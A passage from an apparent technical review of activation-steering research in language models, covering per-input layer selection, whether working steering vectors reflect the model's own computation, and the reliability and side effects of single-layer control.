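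Even steering five layers had an uneven effect on what the model wrote. On conversations unlike those used to make the vectors, difference-of-means steering at twice the standard dose moved the model's judgement of the stakes by more than the full gap (an NIE of 1.34). But when a second model rated how seriously the replies treated the situation, the score rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. Ratings for deception never moved by more than 1.4 points. Sycophancy rose from about 1 to 9.4 at the standard dose, but coherence fell to 4.2, from 9.2 at half the dose. So steering a window of layers can change how a model judges a text without reliably controlling what it writes.

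### The best layer can depend on the input

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, built a tiny network to prove that there may be no single layer that is best for every input. The network's state is a pair of numbers, which layer 1 looks up for each of four possible inputs, t1 to t4. Layer 2 only replaces negative numbers with zero. A third layer computes the logits, and a formula turns these into a score for the behaviour.

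The score is 2a − 1 + g(b), where (a, b) is the output of layer 2. The function g falls from 0 at b = 0 to −3 at b = 4, stays at −3 until b = 12, then rises to 0 at b = 16 and 3 at b = 20.

Inputs t1 and t2 show the behaviour, while t3 and t4 don't. The difference of means between these groups, with t3 counted three times as often as t4, gives a steering vector of (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. Adding the vector once, at one layer or the other, gives these scores:

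| Input | Pair at layer 1 | Unsteered | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| t2 | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| t3 | (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| t4 | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

For t3, steering at layer 1 gives (1, −14). Layer 2 then turns the −14 into zero, so only the helpful increase in a remains. Steering at layer 2 instead gives (1, 4), at the bottom of the dip. The results reverse for t4, because the edit at layer 1 lowers b from 16 to 10, inside the dip, while the edit at layer 2 raises b to 20, beyond the dip.

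The averages are 0 without steering, 0.5 at layer 1 and 2 at layer 2, so a sweep would choose layer 2. But steering at layer 2 gives worse results on t1 and t3 than not steering at all. Choosing the right layer for each input would average 3.5.

The proof shows that such a network can exist, but not that real networks behave this way. It depends on the dip in g. If g only rose or only fell, one layer would be at least as good as the other for all four inputs. Gadgil and colleagues defend the dip by arguing that a behaviour usually isn't a simple function of next-token scores. But their main experiments measure the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers, which equals the difference between their logits. Any variation between inputs in those experiments must therefore come from how the layers process the edit.

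The best layer to steer varied considerably between questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers), which were tested on 13 sets of 1,000 two-choice questions about traits such as narcissism and openness. A question's steerability is the slope of a line fitted to results at seven steering strengths, and it gives the gain in the log-odds of the trait's answer for each unit of α. With difference-of-means vectors, using the best layer for each question instead of the best fixed layer raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

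Finding a question's best layer this way means trying every layer and checking which helps the desired answer most. To avoid that, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the layer from the prompt. A separate text model turns the prompt into a vector, and the network picks a layer from that vector. They tested it on held-out questions with two kinds of steering vector, an ordinary difference of means and a vector that another small network tailors to each prompt:

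| Model and steering vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Steered the right way, fixed | Steered the right way, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, difference of means | 1.26 | 1.50 | 75% | 85% |
| Llama, tailored vector | 2.10 | 2.36 | 90% | 92% |
| Qwen, difference of means | 1.49 | 1.68 | 83% | 85% |
| Qwen, tailored vector | 1.89 | 2.07 | 88% | 92% |

The predictor raised steerability for difference-of-means vectors by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, about a third and a seventh, respectively, of the gain that the best layer for each question would have given. The gains held up when the prompt included added text that encouraged or discouraged the trait. But in both models, a tailored vector at one fixed layer did better than a difference-of-means vector at a predicted layer. Better vectors may therefore remove some of the apparent need to vary the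 layer.

Results for Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, fit this explanation. Predicting which layer to steer raised steerability from 0.23 to 0.99 with difference-of-means vectors, but only from 0.87 to 0.98 with tailored vectors.

The second- and third-best layers for each question also beat the fixed layer on average, but the fourth-best did not. This helps explain how a predictor that often misses the best layer can still be useful.

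### Choosing several layers for each input

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) extended this approach to sets of layers. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, which each have 32 layers, on yes/no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness. For every question, they steered each layer alone and measured how much this raised the probability of the answer that matches the trait. They then steered the layers with the largest individual effects at the same time.

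This ranking takes 32 steered runs per question, while an exhaustive search over sets of three layers tries 4,960 sets. Across 24 combinations of trait, model and dose schedule, the exhaustive search never beat the ranking by more than about 2.6 percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant in 15 of them.

The ranking works because the interaction between two layers is tiny compared with their separate effects. The layers that have an effect lie in a narrow middle band, where their steering vectors point in similar directions (average cosine similarity 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya), and they act as near-substitutes. On questions with room for improvement, a third of the three-layer sets chosen by exhaustive search in Llama, and 61% in Aya, included one of the bottom three layers, which do almost nothing. At most two layers in those sets had much effect.

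The table shows the average probability of the matching answer in Llama over the six traits. Without steering it was 78%.

| How the layers are chosen | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same layers for every question on a trait | 85% | 86% | 82% |
| Ranked for each question, using the correct answer | 87% | 93% | 95% |
| Predicted from the prompt | 87% | 92% | 94% |

Choosing layers separately for each question, instead of using the same ones for all, added about 2 points when steering one layer and 13 when steering three. The gain grew because going from one layer to three raised the average by about 8 points when the layers were chosen for each question and lowered it by about 3 when they were not. The same three edits raise the matching answer on some questions and lower it on others, and Nelwan and Wicaksono argue that the direction of the push matters more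 than its size.

However, the first two rows depend on already knowing which answer counts as correct for each question, whether to rank the layers or to search all the sets. Nobody has this information in practice, so the last row uses predictions instead. A small network ranks the layers from the prompt, as in *Where to Steer*. In the full method, a classifier also predicts the matching answer, and a stopping rule uses that prediction to decide how many layers to steer.

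On questions with room for improvement, the predicted ranking averaged 93% of the exhaustive search's gain in Llama and 65% in Aya. But the classifier that predicts the answer was wrong on only 3.4% of the test questions, so for questions like these, printing its prediction would be simpler than steering and about as accurate. The method would be more valuable for open-ended writing, where no classifier can supply the reply, but Nelwan and Wicaksono did not test it there.

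### One layer may be enough without being best

Still, one layer often achieves much of what several can. Vectors trained for maths at the best single layer did nearly as well as vectors at every layer. In the table above, the best fixed layer achieved a little over 40% of the gain from three layers chosen for each question.

Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, found that steering a 36-layer model with difference-of-means vectors at layers 18 to 20 (relative depth 0.51 to 0.57) imitated an author's style about as well as steering it with predicted vectors at all 36 layers. The vectors came from different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers, but steering every layer had no obvious advantage.

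Steering more layers can also make results worse. When Gadgil and colleagues added a second predicted layer, steerability in Llama rose from 1.50 to 1.75 with difference-of-means vectors but fell from 2.36 to 1.19 with tailored ones. But on open-ended questions about common misconceptions, extra layers helped both kinds of vector. Nelwan and Wicaksono used a fixed set of layers. When they steered one layer, 12 right answers out of 2,400 became wrong. When they steered five, 249 right answers became wrong and 228 wrong answers became right.

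The text itself can also collapse. Nelwan and Wicaksono asked the steered models to explain their answers and counted a severe failure whenever perplexity rose by more than 100. They found 942 failures, of which 915 came from a single trait in Llama, the desire to create allies. For that trait, there were 30 failures with three layers steered, 261 with four and 624 with five. Such collapse is evidently not typical, but where it happens, it gets worse quickly with each added layer.

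Most of these experiments gave each extra layer a full-sized vector, so the total dose grew with the number of layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono also tried dividing each vector by the square root of the number of layers, but three layers together still received 1.7 times the nominal dose of one. The gains from extra layers and the collapses may therefore both come partly from the larger total dose. Of the comparisons here, only Zhao's held the total dose fixed.

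One layer is best if no other layer or set of layers would do better at the same total dose. The variation between inputs is evidence against this claim, even if steering at several layers turns out to help mostly by increasing the dose. For one layer to be enough, editing it only has to meet a stated goal, such as changing the answer on 80% of prompts while keeping the text coherent. With difference-of-means steering in Llama-2, the best fixed layer would be enough if the goal were to push 70% of questions the right way. It would fall short of 80%, a goal the predicted layer would meet.

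Steering at more layers won't achieve every goal either. Every selection method that Nelwan and Wicaksono tried, including the exhaustive search, failed on 155 of the 206 questions where the models strongly favoured the other answer. Many late layers together produce Phi-4's wrong signs, which were similarly hard to flip near the output.

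## Whether a working handle shows how the model produces the behaviour

Suppose that adding a vector at one layer makes a model's replies more polite. This result alone does not show that the model sets its level of politeness at that layer, or that the vector is its representation of politeness. Together, those conclusions involve four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about a site | Evidence it needs |
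|---|---|
| A probe can read politeness there | The probe predicts politeness on new examples and beats one trained on shuffled labels |
| Editing the site changes politeness | Replies become more or less polite, while a random vector of equal length has little effect |
| The model normally uses the site for politeness | Removing or swapping what the model itself holds there changes politeness, and later layers treat an edited value as they would a natural one |
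| The model computes politeness there | The information first appears in what that layer adds, and the behaviour fails without that addition |

None of these claims follows from the one above it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion could still be decoded with a probe at the last layer, where adding an emotion vector had almost no effect. A model can also use a site without computing anything there, because the residual stream carries a value forward until a later layer uses it.

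### Three levels of causal question

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims by the three levels of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. For politeness, the levels are:

- Association: do the model's states differ between polite and rude replies? Recording the states is enough to answer this.
- Intervention: does changing the state change how polite the replies are on average? This requires an edit.
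- Counterfactual: would this particular rude reply have been polite if the state had been different? This also requires deciding what else stays the same.

Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. A probe provides evidence of association, while steering provides evidence of intervention. In symbols, steering shows that

p(y | do(h := h + αv))

changes with α. Here y is the reply, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the state instead of waiting for it to occur.

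Joshi and colleagues conclude that a vector which reliably makes replies more polite gives the experimenter a control handle on politeness. Saying that the model represents politeness along that vector is a stronger claim, because it implies that the vector is a variable in the model's own computation. The vector might mix politeness with formality, or work through a shortcut that the model never uses on its own, and other vectors might also work. The stronger claim would be better supported if the vector worked across different kinds of conversation, left other traits unchanged and combined as expected with the rest of the computation.

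Counterfactual claims are in some ways easier to test on language models than on people, because an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without an edit, while a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Claims about necessity, such as "without this layer, the reply would have been rude", are harder because other layers may compensate when one is missing. The answer then depends on whether the experimenter lets them compensate. Joshi and colleagues leave open when swapping states between runs can settle such claims.

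They also checked the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. Their count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use to mean only that a probe can recover the information.

### Editing a fact where the model doesn't seem to store it

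Researchers ran into this problem earlier, when they tried to change the facts a model recalls. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in editing it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly.

To locate a fact such as "Paris is located in France", researchers added noise to the model's input for "Paris", restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLPs, and measured how far the probability of "France" recovered. To edit the fact, they changed the weights of a single MLP so that the model gave a different country.

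Localisation results, which estimate how strongly a layer carries a fact, barely predicted how well an edit at that layer would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the localisation results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between localisation and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

The gain is only 0.1% partly because the edits worked so well. Average success exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for localisation to explain. But edits succeeded even at layers where the model showed little sign of holding the fact, which is more telling than the small gain. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at others. They conclude that locating a fact and finding a good place to change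 it are different problems.

If an edit can succeed at many layers, success at one layer is weak evidence that the model normally relies on that layer. The same reasoning applies to steering, although steering changes the residual stream and these edits changed weights.

### Waking a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an edit can also work through a direction the model doesn't normally use. They studied edits that copy the component along one direction from one run into another and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

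For example, suppose a model's state is (4, 0) for polite requests and (0, 0) for rude ones. Later layers don't use the first number. Raising the second number would make the reply polite, but it is zero for every request.

If we now copy the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from the polite run into the rude one, the rude request's state becomes (2, 2). The reply turns polite because the second number has risen, although neither request raises that number without the edit. The diagonal direction works because it combines a number that distinguishes the requests with a number that affects the reply, and in the unedited model no single number does both.

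The difference of means between these two requests is (4, 0), and adding it would do nothing. The risk of activating a dormant pathway is therefore greatest for directions that training has selected for their effect. A difference-of-means vector can still activate one if it has a small component along that pathway and is added at a large scale.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions inside the MLPs of GPT-2, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. They argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to this problem. They also suggest that the problem could explain the results on editing facts, since changing an MLP's weights can open a dormant route whether or not the MLP stores the fact.

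Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. The test for an illusion removes the part of a direction that the next weights map to zero, then checks whether the effect shrinks. In a three-unit example network, even the one unit that carries the signal fails this test, because the remaining direction keeps only 20% of the effect. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because swaps inside the MLPs produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time.

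Both groups expect the geometry behind these cases to be common. They disagree about whether a direction found this way misleads the researcher or reveals real structure in the network. On either view, a changed output doesn't establish that the model uses the same pathway in ordinary runs.

### Many vectors can steer equally well

Even when an edit acts through the model's normal route, its direction may not be the model's own. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from an approximation for small edits. Adding αv changes the logits by about αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each logit is to each number in the stream. If u is a direction that the logits ignore, then Ju = 0 and:

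J(v + u) = Jv

If u has no effect on the output, the vectors v and v + u steer equally well. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.2. No test of the output could show which of them the model uses.

The proof holds only within this linear approximation. It also treats J as fixed, but J changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another.

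The argument is weakest at the last layer, where J is the unembedding apart from the final rescaling. The unembedding has many more rows than the residual stream has dimensions, so probably almost no direction leaves every logit unchanged. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because most behaviours depend on only a few logits. Any two vectors that raise the logit of one tool's name relative to another's by the same amount will switch the tool equally well, whatever else they change.

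Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including politeness, at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (layer 16 of 32) and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (layer 18 of 36). They added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and scored the replies with classifiers. Politeness scores changed by an average of 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.12 in Qwen, below the 0.2 that the researchers had set as negligible. Random vectors usually do little on their own, so these small changes aren't surprising.

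In a more demanding test, they compared the difference of means with the direction along which the same states varied most. The two politeness vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 in both models, and their scores differed by 0.09 standard deviations in Llama and 0.25 in Qwen. For sentiment in Llama, the similarity was −0.54, yet the scores differed by only 0.19. Vectors that point in partly opposite directions should push sentiment in opposite directions, so similar scores could mean that neither vector had much effect at that strength. The algebra is better evidence than these experiments that a working vector need not be unique.

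### An edit that later steps compute from

Stronger evidence requires a task in which the experimenter knows what the model should do with an edited value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built such a task in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of each state is a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves. They used two sets of rules, one from each of the mathematical groups Q8 and D8.

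The researchers edited the residual stream entering layer 12 (relative depth 0.44) at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit. They added the difference between the average states for the two bit values, restricted to 16 directions. The written text stayed the same, so it could show "1" while the residual stream carried the state for 0.

Varying the next move can show whether the edit changed the value the model computes from or simply favours writing 1. Suppose the bit is 1 in the text and the edit sets it to 0. If the next move flips the bit, a model that computes from the edited value will write 1, while a model that computes from the text will write 0. But an edit that simply favours 1 would also produce a 1. If the next move leaves the bit alone, a model that computes from the edited value will write 0, while an edit that favours 1 will still produce a 1. A real change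 of state should therefore have different effects under different moves.

| Test | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| Next bit follows the edited state | 80% | 91% |
| The same, after a control edit | about 2% | about 2% |
| Lead of the actual move's result over another move's result | 57 points | 68 points |
| Next bit follows the current move when the copied state came with a conflicting next bit | 80% | 90% |

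The control edits used random directions or directions outside the chosen 16. For the last row, Shih and colleagues copied the state from another run whose next bit differed from the one the current move required. The model usually applied the current move to the copied state, so the edit had supplied a state rather than the answer itself. In Mistral-7B, the next bit followed the edited state 93% of the time for Q8 and 94% for D8.

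Those tests gave the model a correct record of the earlier states. When the model wrote its own record, the next bit followed the edit 66% of the time for Q8 and 90% for D8. The Q8 result was just below the team's 70% pass mark. The final answer followed the edited state in 72% of cases for Q8 and 85% for D8. These figures cover only the runs in which the model's record was correct up to the edit, which was 46% of runs for Q8 and 77% for D8.

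The experiment also shows that a probe can read a value at a site even when the model doesn't use it there. The probe read the current bit perfectly in every version of the model, because the bit was the token itself. But in the original model, and in one trained to give only the final answer, the next bit followed the edit about half the time, the rate expected by chance. Only the model trained to write each state had learned to compute from that site.

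Layer 12 is a good handle on a value that the model reads about ten layers later. For Q8, blocking a single attention connection at layer 22 (relative depth 0.81), from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next bit, removed 94% of the effect. For D8, no single connection accounted for more than 24%, and a set of four accounted for 69%. An edit to the same token above layer 22 would miss the main route in Q8.

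This is strong evidence of normal use, but only for a model trained to write and read exactly this kind of state. There is no known rule for what the next word should be if a model's politeness value changes.

### Working vectors that are far larger than natural changes

Shih and colleagues tested a weaker prediction for ordinary steering. If a vector works by putting the model in the state it normally reaches during a task, then copying that natural state should also work, and so should a vector no larger than the natural change.

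The experimenters used function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. A prompt might give ten English words with their Spanish translations and then ask for another translation. A shuffled version pairs the words with the wrong translations, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. The experimenters edited the last token of the shuffled prompt and measured how much the correct answer gained relative to an alternative.

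The experiment used one task per model, with a layer and strength at which steering worked well. Qwen2.5-7B turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, with the edit at block 7 of 28. Llama-3.1-8B translated English into Spanish, with the edit at block 8 of 32. Both sites are at a relative depth of about 0.26. The table compares each edit with a reference edit, which copied the last token's states from the correct prompt at the chosen block and every later block.

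| Edit to the last token | Qwen, share of reference gain | Llama, share of reference gain |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state at the chosen block only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at working strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural direction, as long as the working vector | 61% | −10% |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 67% | −3% |
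| Random vector, same length | 18% | −32% |

Neither prediction held. The natural state at one block and the function vector at natural size each gave under 2% of the reference gain. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

The reference was bound to do well because it copied the last layer's state, which determines the next token. The natural state at block 7 or 8 might have little effect because the model hasn't yet written what the vector contains. The heads that supply the function vectors are in later layers, 16 to 18 in Qwen and 13 in Llama. The natural information about the task might also be at earlier tokens, which the edit left unchanged. The result rules out only the idea that the vector recreates the natural state at that block and token.

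Direction mattered in Llama, where only the translation vector worked. In Qwen, a vector for a different task did at least as well as the past-tense vector. Shih and colleagues caution against treating this as a general difference between the models, since the task, layer and strength also differed.

A further experiment tested whether a function vector causes a lasting change of state by adding the vector at its usual layer and subtracting it again at a later layer. If the model had already turned the vector into a task state of its own, the effect would have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen (relative depth 0.81 to 0.89) and 18 to 25 in Llama (0.58 to 0.81). The model therefore still depended on the added vector over most of its depth.

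The other experiment applied function vectors to the state-tracking model on Q8. They produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But the two edits had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the directions that held the hidden bit. Judging by the outputs alone, both edits would have seemed to change the same internal value. Later layers might still convert one edit into the other, so the comparison shows only that the edits differ where the experimenters made them.

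### A readout can shift without the answer following

Researchers often judge an edit by how much it shifts a lens readout, assuming that a larger shift means a larger effect on behaviour. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested this in Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model. Each prompt contained a passage in one of 20 languages and a table that matched languages to symbols, such as Japanese to K. The model had to give the symbol for the passage's language, which the prompt did not identify.

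At layer 39 (relative depth 0.62), Mazaheri replaced either the whole residual stream, the output of the attention sublayer or the output of one attention head with its counterpart from a prompt in another language. The readout came from a Jacobian lens, which resembles the logit lens but first applies an estimate of how the remaining layers transform the state on average.

All three replacements raised the new language's rank in the readout by amounts within 12% of one another on a logarithmic scale, but their effects on the answer differed 7.4-fold. Replacing the stream raised the new language's symbol over the unrelated options by 2.56, while the other two replacements raised it by 0.44 and 0.35. Replacing the stream changed the answer to the predicted symbol in 29 of 80 trials, replacing the attention output did so in one, and replacing the single head did so in none.

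Replacing the whole stream did more, which makes sense because the stream also contains everything that earlier layers added. The lens showed little of that difference. A readout can confirm that an edit changed how strongly a layer points towards a word, but the size of that change is a poor guide to the edit's effect on behaviour.

In the same study, a probe could still identify a passage's language when the task didn't require it. When the model only had to say whether the passage contained a question mark, the probe was correct 57.5% of the time, compared with at most 9% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

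To test whether the model normally uses this site, Mazaheri replaced the stream at layer 39 with an average state. Accuracy at naming the language fell from 98% to 38%, while accuracy on the question-mark task rose by 8 points. This replacement is better evidence of use than steering, because it removes what the model itself had put there. But accuracy at giving the symbol fell by only 12 points, so the model relied on the site much less for that task.

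The model also doesn't appear to work out the language at layer 39. Attention brought the information to the end of the prompt around that depth, and none of the MLPs tested nearby made a positive contribution. Replacing states in the passage didn't carry the language over either, so the experiments didn't locate where the model computes it.

### What carries over to late layers

The function-vector edits were made at a relative depth of 0.26 and the language edits at 0.62, so applying their lessons to late layers is an inference. The general lesson that an edit can work without matching the model's own computation should still hold, because being near the output doesn't make a match more likely. However, copying the natural state can't fail in the same way at the last layer, because the state copied there determines the next-token probabilities.

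When Shih and colleagues added their function vectors only after the final block, the effect was close to zero in both models (−3% and 6% of the reference gain, with both intervals including zero). They call that set of tests inconclusive because a numerical check narrowly failed. They had also chosen the vectors' strengths for much earlier blocks, so the result is weak evidence about late vectors in general.

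The test that worked for state tracking can't be used at the last layer because it requires a later operation to act on the edited value, and no layers remain. Shih and colleagues class an edit here as a direct effect on the output, which is a weaker finding than control through later layers and much weaker than a change of state.

The model uses the last layer's residual stream for every behaviour, because every token depends on it. Experiments still need to show whether the model normally varies the stream along the steering direction, and which earlier layers produce that variation. The edits to plus and minus signs come closer to showing this than the vector that removed the code fence, because they cancelled something that late MLPs had written. But some of those MLPs may only amplify an earlier preference, so the edits are better evidence that the model normally uses the direction than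 that it computes the behaviour at that layer.

### Control without an explanation

A developer who wants JSON without a code fence may not care how the model chooses its format. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar pragmatic view, that researchers should pick tasks that stand in for their real goals and judge methods by the results. On this view, a steering vector meant to make customer-service replies polite succeeds if the replies are polite and accurate, even if many other vectors would have had the same effect.

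The reply is a good one as long as the inputs resemble those in the tests, because the evidence is then direct and a theory of the mechanism would add little to it. On unfamiliar inputs, success in the tests is no longer enough evidence. Two vectors that work equally well on ordinary complaints might behave differently when a customer writes in another language or asks the model to quote an insult, and tests on ordinary complaints can't reveal that difference.

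Shih and colleagues kept a task the same but changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the new assignment 93% of the time and Llama 70%. The effect of steering didn't switch with the labels, and part of it stayed attached to the same literal label. Someone who had tested only one assignment could have believed that the vector meant "correct answer".

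Joshi and colleagues argue that developers could predict such failures before deployment if they knew which internal variable an edit changes, and under what assumptions. That is plausible, but they don't test whether steering vectors with a verified mechanism fail less often than others. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that matter most to safety. Until there is such evidence, a developer who steers without an explanation has to test the handle on a much wider range of inputs, including some chosen to make it fail.

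## How reliable control from one layer is

A developer who steers at one layer needs to know how often the edit will work and what else it will change. Control can fail in four separate ways, and each needs its own test:

- **Inputs:** on new questions, including kinds that played no part in building the vector, how often does the edit push the right way, and how often does it backfire?
- **Doses:** how wide is the range between a dose that does nothing and one that ruins the text?
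- **Other abilities:** does the model still answer questions and solve problems as well as before?
- **Free text:** if the edit changes the choice between two listed answers, does it also change what the model writes without a list?

### Steering under a limit on lost ability

Raj ran all four tests on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The seven behaviours included sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. With steering towards and away from each behaviour, that makes 56 combinations. For each model and behaviour, Raj searched for the layer where difference-of-means steering had the widest effect in both directions:

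| Model | Number of layers | Layers selected | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11 to 13 | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12 to 16 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32 | 13 to 15 | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17 to 19 | 0.63 to 0.70 |

With the layer fixed, Raj chose the strength α under a limit on lost ability. Three multiple-choice benchmarks set the limit: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a text). For each benchmark k, L_k(α) is the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy. The worst of the three decides:

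C(α) = min L_k(α)

A strength is allowed if C(α) is at least −ε, where ε is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If the lower ends are −1.6, −1.2 and −2.2 points, C(α) is −2.2, so the strength passes the 3-point limit but fails the 1-point limit. Raj chose the allowed strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if none helped, and tested it on new questions without further tuning.

| Limit on loss | Combinations with a non-zero strength | Effect and abilities both held on fresh questions |
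|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

The effect on behaviour was more stable than the loss of ability. Steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 points on fresh ones. With a 1-point limit on lost ability, 23 of the 24 effects held, but only 9 settings stayed within the limit.

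Whether an edit meets that limit depends partly on the sample size. Suppose an edit corrected 60 of 1,500 answers and made another 60 wrong. Average accuracy would not change, but the lower end of the interval for the change would still be more than a point below zero. Raj acknowledges that some of the failures may be due to cautious bounds.

Staying within the limit didn't protect abilities outside the three benchmarks. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, over three times the limit, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The maths test had only 64 questions, so the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 settings. Small disturbances have more chances to do harm in a maths solution, which takes many correct steps in a row, than in a multiple-choice answer, which is a single letter.

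This damage generally increased with the relative dose η, the added vector's length as a fraction of the stream's. Across the 56 settings, the rank correlation between η and the loss in predicting Wikipedia text was 0.82.

Steering one behaviour can also change another. With η fixed at 0.20, Raj steered each behaviour at seven depths from 0.25 to 0.75 and measured the change in the other six. The average change was about 3.6 points near depth 0.42 and 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. Three of the four models steered best around 0.42, so steering at the most effective layer may also change other behaviours more.

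Random vectors of equal length had almost no average effect, and neither did vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels. Random vectors scaled to disturb next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did also had little effect. In individual settings, the shuffled vectors were the strongest control. In Llama 3.1, the real vector's effect exceeded the top of the shuffled range in only 17 of 32 settings, so the average effect can be large even when the contrast between the examples added little in some settings.

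### New subjects and free text

To test the vectors on new inputs, Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and tried them on political questions, then did the reverse. The vectors moved answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and the effect was statistically clear in nine. Vectors that had clearly worked on their own subject typically kept a little under half their effect on the other.

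The results behind these averages vary widely by topic and model. In Llama 3.1, a vector that cut sycophancy by 26 points on research questions cut it by 7 on political ones. In Mistral, the equivalent vector made the model slightly more sycophantic about politics. Hallucination vectors did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They moved answers in the intended direction in seven of eight settings, by 4 to 9 points.

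For free text, the models answered 24 prompts on each of three behaviours, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy followed the steering in both directions. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered, which suggests that the vector disturbed the answers more than it controlled their truthfulness. The ratings also omit the worst failures, because Raj excluded 12 of 288 sets of answers in which at least one answer had not finished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, including 7 of the 24 prompts on which Raj steered it away from refusing.

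### One fixed layer for twenty behaviours

The most impressive result for control from one layer comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*. They steered 20 behaviours, such as keeping things organised, taking financial risks and yielding to pressure, using a single layer per model. Each of their 3,200 scenarios has two sensible options. In one, six bags of groceries are spread over a kitchen counter and floor, and the model decides how to deal with them. In others, the model advises a user or carries out a task.

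To build each vector, they took pairs of short rationales, one for each way of acting, and subtracted the average state over one rationale from the average over the other. They added the vector at every token of the prompt and the reply. For each model, they searched all layers for the layer and two strengths, one in each direction, that gave the widest average swing across all 20 behaviours. At most 1% of replies could lack a readable choice, and at most 5% could be repetitive.

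| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Target choice, steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 0.26 | 16.0% | 26.3% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22 of 80 | 0.28 | 7.5% | 23.0% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 of 28 | 0.41 | 12.7% | 19.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21 of 48 | 0.45 | 5.7% | 16.8% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 of 64 | 0.51 | 8.1% | 23.7% | 86.2% |
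| Gemma-2-2B | 11 of 26 | 0.44 | 12.5% | 19.8% | 74.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 of 42 | 0.49 | 4.7% | 19.5% | 83.2% |
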